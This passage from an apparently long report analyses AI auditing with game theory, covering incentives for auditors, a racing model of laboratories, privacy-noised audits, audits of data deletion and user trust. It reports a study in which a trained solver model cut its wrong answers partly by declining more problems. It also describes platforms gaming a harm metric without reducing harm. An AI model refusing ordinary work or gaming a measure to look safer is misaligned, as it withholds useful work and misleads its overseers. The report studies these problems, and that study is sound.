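| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row determines which incentive works. With a bounty, a good auditor deters the violations it would be paid for catching. It then loses 1 however large the bounty is, so auditors stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a good auditor keeps its payment and a bad one loses it, so the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being good.

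This result differs from the simple audit game, where a larger reward for catching violations made violations rarer, because companies here can observe auditors' quality. In the audit game, the developer chose without knowing whether an audit would take place, so some violations always remained for the overseer to catch. If companies in the market for auditors couldn't observe quality, a bounty of 5 would make investment worthwhile whenever more than a third of companies were unsafe (5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 1). Bounties would then have some effect, but only if violations kept occurring.

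Bova et al. use evolutionary game theory to follow how behaviour changes over time. They simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that mostly imitate more successful peers and very rarely try something new. Bounties leave the market with bad auditors and unsafe companies. Vigilant incentives produce many good auditors, but not everywhere and not permanently. Once companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a bad auditor earns more than a good one (see the table's top row), so standards slip and unsafe behaviour can return. If all companies are unsafe, even a good auditor misses too many violations to cover its costs, which slows the recovery. A payment above about 2.8 would fix this, but Bova et al. warn that payments this high also sustain audits where the risks are low and slowing companies down does more harm than good.

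If a company caught by an auditor must slow to half the speed of a safe one, Bova et al. find that detecting about 60% of violations brings companies' behaviour closest to what society would want. At lower rates, too many companies skip safety work that society would want them to do, while at higher rates auditors also hold back companies whose risks are worth taking. The best rate rises if a disaster would do substantial harm to people outside the industry. The model has no false alarms, so an auditor that sometimes accuses safe companies would probably need to detect more than 60% of violations to deter them equally well.

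The model applies mainly to very dangerous work. If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies racing without auditors skip safety against society's interest only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. The market also works less well with only about ten companies, and the Accord has six.

Vigilant incentives also require the government to find out later which violations an auditor missed. Bova et al. assume it always does. If it discovers only a fraction m of them, a bad auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment has to exceed 1/m to make quality worthwhile. A government that discovers a quarter of missed violations would have to pay more than 4, rather than more than 1. In the Medicare case, the government found out only because the developer told it.

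The Accord has neither kind of incentive, since the company hires the auditor. Bova et al. expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably, which would make good auditors even less profitable than in the model. Recent California laws create a process for validating AI auditors (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). If that process can distinguish good auditors from bad ones, the state could act on quality directly, with less need to wait for missed violations to be discovered.

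### A solver and an auditor trained together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reports an experiment in which one AI model, the auditor, inspects the work of another, the solver. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a solution or declines. The auditor reads the problem and the solution, then either writes one test that it expects the code to fail or lets the code through. Reference tests then show whether the code was correct.

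The researchers scored each result by how much they valued it. A correct solution that the auditor let through scored 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. These scores were not the rewards that trained the models. In each of 80 rounds, the solver learned with a fixed auditor, and then the auditor learned with a fixed solver. A controller measured the average score on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round.

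For comparison, the researchers trained two other pairs with fixed rewards, and one solver without an auditor. At the start of training, 61.9% of all responses were wrong solutions. The table gives the share at the end.

| Training method | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
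| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards cut wrong solutions by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, the rate of wrong solutions was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for the pair with a fixed reward for correctness. The solver achieved this partly by declining to answer more often. It solved fewer of these problems than that pair's solver, and its average score fell below the untrained model's. When it did answer, it was right more often than any of the others.

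The researchers trained each version only once, so the small differences among the three alternatives mean little. The gap between them and the changing rewards is much larger, but further runs could change its size.

The result most relevant to companies is probably that fixed rewards failed. Both fixed schemes looked reasonable, but training an auditor alongside the solver left the error rate almost unchanged. A regulator that sets its fines once may also see little improvement. Adjusting the rewards during training worked better, but that remedy is harder to apply to companies. The controller could use reference tests to check which solutions were correct, and it could change both players' rewards 80 times. A government seldom learns for certain which releases were safe, and it can't revise its penalties every few weeks. Companies also plan ahead and lobby against rules they dislike, while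 these models only adjusted to their training signal.

The refusals more closely resemble one way a developer might respond to pressure from auditors. It could reduce its violations by releasing less, and a regulator that counts only violations would overlook the loss from fewer releases.

### Safety effort and speed

An audit may lead a laboratory to do more safety work without slowing it down. Gan's model separates the effect on safety work from the effect on speed. In the model, three laboratories each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. They race from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by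 2.5, but finishing first doesn't guarantee the prize.

Delay gives safety research time to make each later stage less dangerous. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the whole race. In equilibrium, the laboratories speed up until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three, they would accept delay until V fell to r, or 0.25%. A single laboratory demands so much more because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and because a month's delay improves its rivals' chances of the prize.

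At these values, racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, that share falls to 0.06%, the race takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The Accord changes none of the terms in the equation, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Its audits can reduce risk only by increasing the amount or the quality of safety work. The table shows what happens if every laboratory has to devote more of its computing power to safety. The second column is an estimate interpolated from Gan's results for different rates of safety learning. The other columns are his own figures.

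| Safety share | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share chosen | Risk after laboratories respond | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | about 65% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | about 46% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If the laboratories kept the same speed, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would cut the risk by about 29 percentage points. But safer development makes a month of delay less valuable, so the laboratories speed up and lose about a quarter of that gain. The risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, and audits that achieved this would be well worth having.

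A voluntary promise to slow down would reduce the risk less than a common rule. If one laboratory cut its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. The rivals would also have no reason to match the cut, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the laboratories would put 50% into research. Gan therefore assumes that laboratories race this fast and calculates what would change their behaviour. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the month's delay has to reduce the hazard by only 1.7% to be worthwhile, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces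 the assumed speed. The result that audits alone don't remove the incentive to race depends less on these numbers, since it follows from the equation.

The safety shares in the table are also assumed. Gan doesn't model how an audit would produce them, or what happens when the auditor misjudges how much safety work a laboratory did. Without a penalty, the Accord's audits might not change the safety share at all.

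Even without fines, alarms could set a laboratory back in this race if they held up its work. In Gan's model, a three-month hold would lower a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 20% and its chance of the prize from 33% to about 29%. The Accord says companies should fix the problems their auditors find, but it doesn't require them to stop work in the meantime. A required hold would make F positive, and a false alarm would delay a careful laboratory by the same three months.

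### Better audits without a penalty

A more accurate audit helps a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, whether or not a penalty follows. Suppose a developer intends to be careful but 10% of its systems have a serious fault, and it fixes every fault the auditor finds. Raising the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the share of faulty releases from 4% to 1%. A developer that skipped the work on purpose already knows about the fault, so the better audit gives it no reason to act. The Accord's audits are therefore better suited to trembles than to deliberate shortcuts. OpenAI said its models committed the Medicare breach without the company intending it, and the company discovered the breach through its own review.

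Customers could penalize deliberate shortcuts by taking their business elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shortcut is worth 2 to a developer and that a public alarm would cost it 8 in lost business, but only 30% of alarms become public. The average penalty after an alarm is then 2.4. With the fair test, violating adds 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the developer's expected losses, which is too little to deter it. If every alarm became public, violating would add 4, and the developer would comply. A much better test, with d = 0.95 and α = 0.02, would also deter it without more publicity, since 2.4 × 0.93 is about 2.2. Accuracy and publicity can partly replace each other, but if no alarm ever becomes public, accuracy has no effect on the developer's choice.

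Companies may publish good results voluntarily. Bova et al. suggest that a company might pay more for a prestigious auditor, and might win users from rivals by showing that its evaluation was more reliable. Once outsiders know that every signatory has an auditor, they might also treat silence as a bad sign. But a company can have innocent reasons for keeping a report private, such as security, and customers can't easily compare published reports when auditors use different tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That worry does little harm to a careless company if the public can't tell careless companies from careful ones.

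Courts and existing laws may be a stronger substitute. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are pursuing alleged harms from AI more aggressively, and that Illinois law now requires safety audits. Australia's task force is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that governments should consider enforcing their laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI.

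Lawsuits usually follow harm, so a company would rarely be sued over a shortcut that an auditor catches and the company repairs in time. Ignoring an alarm is riskier for the company, because if the system later causes harm, a plaintiff who obtains the audit report can use it to argue that the company knew of the problem. That gives companies a reason to act on alarms, but also a reason to hire auditors who put little in writing.

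## Audits with noise added for privacy, and audits of data deletion

An audit of an AI system may use records about real people, such as job applicants or patients, and very precise results can reveal something about them. A regulator may therefore add noise to the results. It must then choose which results get the most noise, and a developer that knows the choice can plan around it. When an audit checks whether a developer has deleted data from a model, the developer also affects how much the auditor can see, because careless deletion is easier to detect.

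### Dividing precision among harms

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε (plus a tiny constant in some versions). A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. When a regulator publishes several results about the same people, the ε values add up. A limit on the total is a privacy budget, which the regulator divides among the results.

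Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study how to divide an audit's privacy budget among different harms. A harm might be the extra rate at which a screening system wrongly flags members of one group. The regulator first announces how much of the budget, and how much of its capacity for follow-up investigations, each harm will get. The developer sees the announcement and decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm. An audit service then publishes a noisy figure for each harm.

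Burnat and Davidson measure how informative a test is by

I = (d − α) / (1 − α),

which is 0 for a worthless test and 1 for one that never misses. The fair test from the audit game (d = 0.6, α = 0.1) scores 0.56. In their examples, the score follows the curve I(ε) = 1 − e^(−κε), where κ is higher for harms that are easier to measure. With κ = 1, the first unit of privacy budget raises I to 0.63 and the second adds only 0.23.

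The developer wants to limit the harm that the audit exposes without spending much. Its exposure to each harm is π·I(ε)·g(x), where π is the harm's share of follow-up and g(x) is the harm that remains after effort x. If that effort costs c(x), the developer's best choice for every harm it works on satisfies

π·I(ε)·|g′(x)| = (1 + λ)·c′(x).

The left side is the exposure that a little more effort would remove, and the right side is what that effort costs. The term λ is positive only if the developer has spent its whole safety budget, so that more effort on one harm means less on another. When π·I(ε) is low, effort brings the developer little benefit, so the developer puts less effort into preventing the harms that the regulator measures least precisely or rarely follows up. The developer has exactly one best response to each announcement, so the prediction doesn't depend on how it breaks ties.

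The regulator tries to minimise the "observability gap", Burnat and Davidson's term for the sum of the remaining harms, each multiplied by its social importance and by 1 − π·I(ε). In one of their examples, three harms start at size 1, and the first is three times as important as each of the others.

| | Equal split | Split that favours the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
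| Privacy budget ε | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Informativeness | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.26, 0.26 |
| Harm remaining | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Harm weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The second split lowers the gap by 17%, but it lowers the weighted harm by only 5%, and the unweighted sum of the three harms rises from 2.51 to 2.59. Most of the reduction in the gap comes from observing the important harm more accurately, which is useful if the regulator acts on what it observes but doesn't by itself make the system safer.

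Burnat and Davidson prove that a regulator does not always do best by dividing precision in proportion to the size of each harm. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, but κ is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If each gets ε = 1, a little more precision improves the second test more than the first, because the first is already good. With follow-up divided equally, the best split is about 0.87 for the first harm and 1.13 for the second. The regulator therefore needs to know how important each harm is, how much more precision would improve its test, and how strongly the developer would respond.

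Burnat and Davidson also tested an algorithm that improves the split step by step while anticipating the developer's response, using simulated audits with 50 random draws per setting. Compared with an equal split, it lowered the observability gap by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. It also beat a split in proportion to importance by 13–20%, which is roughly the benefit of anticipating the developer's response. When the total privacy budget was only 0.1, all the methods did about equally well. The simulations assume that the developer responds optimally, and whether real developers would shift their safety work like this is still an open question.

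These results depend on the regulator committing to a split that the developer can see. If the developer couldn't see it, the split couldn't influence the developer's effort, and the regulator would aim its precision at the harms it expected to remain.

### Noise in the Meta settlement

A similar audit already exists in advertising, though Burnat and Davidson don't claim that regulators audit AI harms in this way. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. It agreed to make the people who see each ad more similar, by sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. The settlement's measure, called variance, is the share of an ad's views that would have to go to other groups for the two audiences to match. Variance must stay below 5% for a set proportion of ads, and below 10% for a larger proportion. The consultancy Guidehouse,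 which Meta proposed and pays, checks the figures.

Meta adds differential-privacy noise to its demographic measurements so that its ad system can't learn the traits of individuals. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) tested the effect on synthetic data. Adding noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and reduced the share of ads within the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. Over 30 runs on the same data, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

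The noise made Meta look worse because variance counts a difference in either direction, so two audiences that match exactly will look slightly different once Meta adds noise. The noise therefore mostly causes false alarms. Meta told Guidehouse that its discussions with the Justice Department about the targets had covered the use of noise, so the targets may already allow for it. Meta met all the targets in the first reporting period, from January to April 2023.

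*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out a bigger problem, which is that Meta adds the noise itself and doesn't tell the reviewer the value of ε. If an outsider's test disagrees with Meta's figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether noise explains the difference. The results on dividing a privacy budget assume that the regulator or a trusted service adds the noise. They don't apply when the developer controls the noise, because the developer can then decide how much the audit reveals. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require certification that the company has applied differential privacy properly.

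### Deleting data from a trained model

European and Chinese law give people a right to have their personal data deleted. A model trained on the data keeps traces of it, so deleting the stored record isn't enough. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove most of the data's influence. Unlearning usually makes the model less accurate, which gives developers a reason to do it badly.

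Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a developer that chooses how much influence to leave and an auditor that chooses how many tests to run. Let r be the remaining influence, from 0 for complete deletion to infinity for a developer that ignores the requests. The definition of r follows differential privacy: it limits how easily anyone can distinguish the model from one that never saw the data. If the auditor runs n independent tests and treats a single failure as a violation, it detects one with probability

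1 − ξⁿ·e^(−nr).

The factor ξ is slightly below 1 and mainly reflects false alarms. Lin and colleagues set it to 1 in their main analysis, which assumes there are no false alarms, and report that their main conclusions also hold for other values. But false alarms could make a large difference to an innocent developer. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, ten tests would have a 40% chance of accusing a developer that had deleted everything.

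If caught, the developer pays a fine F and has to delete down to a legal minimum, r₀. The auditor keeps the fine, pays c for each test and also prefers a low r. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, as in an unannounced inspection. The auditor's best response is to run ln(Fr/c)/r tests if r is above c/F, and none otherwise. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which neither side randomises, so refinements have nothing to choose between. The equilibrium value of r solves

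[(F + K/r₀)·r − K]·ln(Fr/c) = K,

where K measures how much deletion damages the model and grows with the square of the share of data to delete. The auditor always runs some tests, and the developer never deletes everything.

The table gives the solutions to this equation for two illustrative fines. The other values come from the paper's simulations (c = 1, r₀ = 0.1 and K = 2,000 times the squared share), and ξ is 1.

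| Fine | Share of data to delete | Remaining influence r | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.20 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.22 | 3.6 | 54% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.22 | 3.6 | 55% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.11 | 10.8 | 71% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.15 | 10.1 | 77% |
| 30 | 25% | 0.16 | 9.8 | 79% |

As people ask for more deletion, thorough deletion costs the developer more, so the developer leaves more of the deleted data's influence in the model. Each test is then more likely to detect a violation. When the fine is high, the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch more violations, which Lin and colleagues call the unlearning audit paradox. A fall in the number of tests may therefore mean that compliance has got worse.

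The effect is small in this example, where the number of tests falls by 9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect fits developments in China, where fines are steeper than in the EU and rules from 2025 call for less frequent audits of how companies handle personal data. A regulator could have many other reasons to cut audits, so this is weak support for the model.

This auditor keeps the fines, so larger fines improve compliance, as they did in the single audit when the overseer kept them. With 5% of the data to delete, raising the fine from 2 to 10 cuts r from 0.60 to 0.20. Raising it from 10 to 30 triples the number of tests but only cuts r to 0.11, so the gains shrink as fines rise.

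In the model, with a fine of 30 and only 3% of the data to delete, the developer deletes more thoroughly than the law requires (r = 0.08), yet it still pays the fine 58% of the time. This happens because the tests detect any remaining influence without comparing it with the legal minimum. A real auditor would need a test that can make this comparison to avoid punishing developers who obey the law.

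Lin and colleagues also consider an auditor that announces the number of tests first. This always raises the auditor's payoff, but it doesn't always improve deletion. In the original game the number of tests is secret and can't influence the developer, so the auditor considers only fines and costs when choosing it. Because an announcement does influence the developer, an auditor that cares mostly about revenue will promise fewer tests. With a fine of 30, 5% of the data to delete and equal weight on revenue and deletion, the auditor would announce about 7.3 tests instead of running 10.8, and r would rise from 0.11 to 0.13. The people who asked for deletion, who are not players in the game, would be worse off. In the paper's simulations, which use a small classifier of handwritten digits, announcing the tests made both the auditor and the developer better off.

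### A measure the developer can move

Random noise doesn't depend on what the developer wants. An auditor who knows the error rates can allow for the noise, and running more tests can often reduce it. More data won't help if the developer can improve the measure without improving what it is supposed to track.

The Meta settlement also has this weakness. Its measure counts how often people see an ad, not how many different people see it. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of real ads with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same money. Meta could satisfy the measure while housing ads reached a smaller audience.

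Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, look for a measure that avoids this problem for platforms that recommend content. British and European regulators increasingly accept numerical measures of harmful exposure as evidence of compliance. But a detector may give different scores to equivalent versions of the same content, so a platform's average score can fall while users see just as much harmful material. They propose that the regulator publish in advance which versions count as equivalent, and give every version the highest score in its group. Switching between equivalent versions then doesn't change the platform's score.

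With this change, the score M comes with a certificate:

true harmful exposure ≤ M/a + b.

Here a is the lowest score of any harmful group, and b is a limit on labelling errors. If M is 0.20, a is 0.85 and the labels are all correct, at most 23.5% of what users see is harmful. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.18, the maximum share of harmful content is about 40%. If the detector gives one kind of harm a score of only 0.05, M/a is 4, and the certificate is useless because exposure already can't exceed 100%.

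The error limit b has to hold for every item separately, not just on average, because the platform decides what users see. If 2% of items have the wrong label, an auditor that samples items at random can expect an error of about 2%, but those items could make up most of what users see. A limit on every item requires much more labelling than a limit on the average.

Burnat and Davidson compared the two ways of scoring on 500 synthetic catalogues, in which a platform maximised engagement while keeping the regulator's score at or below 0.20. When the regulator scored each version separately, everything the platform showed was harmful. With group scores, the harmful share fell to 11.6% on average. Engagement also fell, from 0.89 to 0.68, so platforms would have a reason to resist the change. The catalogues favoured group scoring because the detector recognised every kind of harm fairly well.

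The regulator has to publish the groups first and keep them fixed, but the certificate then holds whatever content the platform chooses, even by mistake, so trembles of any size don't affect it. By contrast, the privacy-budget results require a developer that sees the regulator's commitment and responds optimally, and the unlearning audit paradox comes from a simultaneous-move game.

The certificate covers only the published groups, not new kinds of content or a platform's lobbying over which versions count as equivalent. A platform that can no longer improve its score by choosing among versions would probably do less to prevent harms that the groups leave out or that the detector barely picks up.

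A regulator could also keep using a measure that people can manipulate, and audit the information behind it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies this for lenders that score loan applicants. Without audits, the usual advice is to give little weight to anything an applicant can fake, which hurts honest applicants. If the lender designs the score and the audits together, some faking remains even under the best policy, so finding some doesn't mean the audits have failed. Das and colleagues assume perfect audits and list noisy or partial verification among the open problems.

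## Users who check developers only some of the time

Users oversee developers too, since they can stop using a system that lets them down. But few have time to verify every answer, and many check less once a system seems reliable. Evolutionary game theory suits a population of millions of users who don't calculate equilibria, because it assumes only that people tend to copy whatever works for others.

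### How strategies spread

The theory starts with a population in which each member follows a fixed strategy, such as always using an AI system. Users meet developers at random and collect payoffs. Now and then, one user compares results with another and may copy them. In several of the models below, a user with average payoff f₁ copies one with average payoff f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

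where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss. Occasionally a user also mutates, which means switching to a random strategy without copying anyone.

If mutations are rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next mutation arrives. The population is therefore almost always uniform, and the model predicts the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over the long run. In infinitely large populations, chance has no effect and the replicator dynamic described earlier applies.

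A state is evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants earns less than everyone else and dies out. When users play only against developers, mutant users never meet one another, so selection doesn't remove a mutant that earns the same as the rest. Evolutionary stability then requires a strict equilibrium, which rules out mixed equilibria like the one in the audit game, although populations may cycle around them.

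### Why regulators stop enforcing

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, applied this method to users who choose whether to adopt a system, developers who choose whether to build it safely, and regulators who choose whether to enforce the rules. A regulator receives funding of 4 whenever a user adopts, whether or not it enforces. Enforcement costs 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, so regulators always earn more by not enforcing. As lax regulators spread, developers stop working safely, however large the fine. Users keep adopting only if an unsafe system still benefits them.

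Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, which recreates the simple inspection game. In one of their examples, enforcement and safety work each cost 0.5, the fine is 1.5, and the reward minus the cost of punishing is also 1.5. If every user adopts, behaviour cycles around a point where one-third of developers are unsafe and one-third of regulators enforce. As with the bounties for auditors discussed earlier, the reward disappears once developers are safe, because regulators then have no unsafe developers to catch.

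They then let users adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. At a cost of 0.5, trust, enforcement and safe development became the norm, but at a cost of 5, conditional trust wasn't enough to produce that outcome.

### Trust and occasional checks

Those users learn a regulator's reputation without giving up any payoff. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users give up some payoff to observe the developer itself, and they meet the same developer for ten rounds. The idea that trust means checking less often comes from earlier work, including *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which found that such strategies do best when the interaction lasts for many rounds.

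A user can always adopt, never adopt, or adopt at first and check every round, continuing only if the developer was safe. Two other strategies require fewer checks. A trusting user starts by checking every round but, after three safe rounds in a row, adopts every round and checks with probability 0.25. A distrusting user also starts by checking every round but, after three unsafe rounds in a row, stops adopting and checks with probability 0.25. If an occasional check contradicts the user's opinion, the user goes back to checking every round.

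The table gives average payoffs per round, with the user's first. It uses the same values as most of the paper's results. Adoption adds 4 to the developer's payoff. It also adds 4 to the user's payoff if the system is safe, but subtracts 0.8 if it is unsafe. Safety work subtracts 0.5 from the developer's payoff, and each check subtracts k from the user's. F is the penalty for each round in which someone adopts an unsafe system.

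| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4, 3.5 | −0.8, 4 − F |
| Never adopts | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Checks every round | 4 − k, 3.5 | −0.08 − k, (4 − F)/10 |
| Trusts after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475k, 3.5 | −0.08 − k, (4 − F)/10 |
| Distrusts after three unsafe rounds | 4 − k, 3.5 | −0.08 − 0.475k, (4 − F)/10 |

The trusting user checks in each of the first three rounds and, on average, in a quarter of the other seven, for an average total of 4.75 checks in ten rounds. An unsafe developer gets only one round of adoption from any user who checks.

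Bashir and colleagues find three simple states that can last:

- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.
- Everyone adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe systems still benefit users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts and developers are safe. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

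In the last state, users trust developers without checking. They can do so safely because the model's law punishes every unsafe release that someone adopts and never punishes a safe one. With the fair test from the audit game, the penalty would have to exceed 1 instead of 0.5. Checks by users can help the population reach the safe state, but they don't determine whether it is stable.

When the penalty is too small, checks can replace part of it. If everyone adopts at first, safe development pays as long as the share of users who check is at least

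r(g − F) / [(r − 1)(b − F)],

where r is the number of rounds, g the cost of safety and b the value of adoption to the developer. With F = 0.1 this is about 11%. There is then a mixed equilibrium in which 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly. The share of safe developers in it depends on the cost of a check: 93% at k = 0.1, 49% at k = 0.5 and 20% at k = 1. Above about 1.07 this equilibrium no longer exists.

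Bashir and colleagues exclude such states because their formulas put some of the shares outside the range from 0 to 1. With the payoffs above, the shares are valid. The equilibrium would also explain their simulations with F = 0.1, where behaviour cycled at k = 0.5 and collapsed to unsafe systems and no adoption at k = 1.

They also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error instead of imitation, again with F = 0.1. At k = 1, enough users kept checking to restrain developers, but at k = 2 safe development disappeared. When the learners tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at k = 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checks, so these random trials alone make about 6% of users check, roughly half the share needed.

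### Mutation and trembles

Trembles and mutations both keep rare actions from disappearing. A player returns to its plan after a tremble, but a mutant keeps its new strategy for a while, and others may copy it. Trembling-hand perfection requires a strategy to remain a best response when others make very rare mistakes, while mutation lets a rare strategy spread if it earns more.

This lets mutation choose between equilibria where perfection can't. Suppose the penalty is 1 and unsafe systems harm users. Safe development with universal adoption is then a strict equilibrium, and so is unsafe development with no adoption. Both are therefore trembling-hand perfect. Mutation favours whichever state is harder to leave. A mutant that earns Δ more than the rest of a population of size Z takes it over with probability

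(1 − e^(−βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−ZβΔ)),

as long as everyone in the other population behaves alike. With the paper's values of Z = 100 and β = 0.1, a developer that becomes safe while nobody adopts loses 0.5 and has about a 0.03% chance of taking over. A user who starts to check at k = 0.1 loses only 0.18 and has a 0.36% chance. If checking does spread, safe developers earn 3.2 more than unsafe ones and quickly replace them.

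The next table shows the share of time that safe, widely used systems prevail when mutations are rare. The shares come from a simplified calculation using the payoffs above, in which users always adopt, never adopt, or trust after three safe rounds.

| Penalty | No users who check | Checks cost 0.1 | Checks cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 60% | 96% | 67% |

Low-cost checks make a large difference even at the higher penalty, where the safe state is stable without them. Bashir and colleagues also found a benefit in simulations with all five strategies. The strategies that check only some of the time raised adoption at every checking cost tested, and were the most common when a check cost less than about 0.2.

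*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes both mutation and slips in a model of pairs of players in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. If a player checks every round and copies what it sees, it retaliates after a single slip, and cooperation can break down. A player that checks only a quarter of the time after trust forms misses most slips. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players slipped 2–3% of the time.

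Occasional checks would also limit the damage from false alarms, a possibility Bashir and colleagues leave out. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 10%, a user who checked a safe developer in all ten rounds would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 39% for the trusting user.

### Media as investigators

Most users can't test a system themselves, but they can follow journalists who do. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can follow a good outlet, which costs money and judges a developer's safety correctly with probability q, or a free one that guesses. They can also choose to adopt every time or never adopt. There is no regulator, so the only penalty for an unsafe developer is losing customers.

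If all users follow the good outlet, safe development pays when

b(2q − 1) > g.

This condition is the same as the audit game's, with d = q, α = 1 − q and a lost sale as the penalty. In the paper's main example, b is 0.4 and g is 0.1, so q must exceed 62.5%.

Users must also want to pay for accurate information. In the same example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, the good outlet costs 0.1, and q is 0.9. Paying is a user's best choice only if between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Above that range, users adopt without checking, which lets unsafe developers return. Below it, they don't adopt AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues observed both outcomes. In one setting, a population that began with 50% safe developers cycled, while one that began with 45% ended up with unsafe systems and no adoption.

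In the main example, 38.6% of the more than one million starting points tested led to this collapse. But in simulations with 100 users, 50 developers and regular mutations, populations that started in the collapsed state consistently escaped it. Here too, mutation moved populations away from a state that would otherwise persist.

Investigators also need a reason to do good work. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators to the model with regulators. A commentator can investigate, at a cost, and always give a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong half the time. Each correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation, and each mistake has a cost of 1. If every user follows commentators, investigating is better than guessing when the reward for a correct recommendation plus the cost of a mistake is more than twice the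 cost of investigating. If investigating costs 0.5, any positive reward is enough, but if it costs 5, the reward has to exceed 9. These rewards depend on the public eventually finding out whether a recommendation was right.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe systems and developers work safely, even though regulators stop enforcing. This only requires safety to cost developers less than a sale is worth to them, which is 4. If commentators report on regulators instead, full cooperation is stable only if enforcement costs less than the regulator's funding of 4 and safety costs less than the fine of 1.5. Investigating developers therefore works under weaker conditions, at least for harms that users suffer themselves, because users have less reason to reject a system that mainly harms other people.

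### Language models in the three roles

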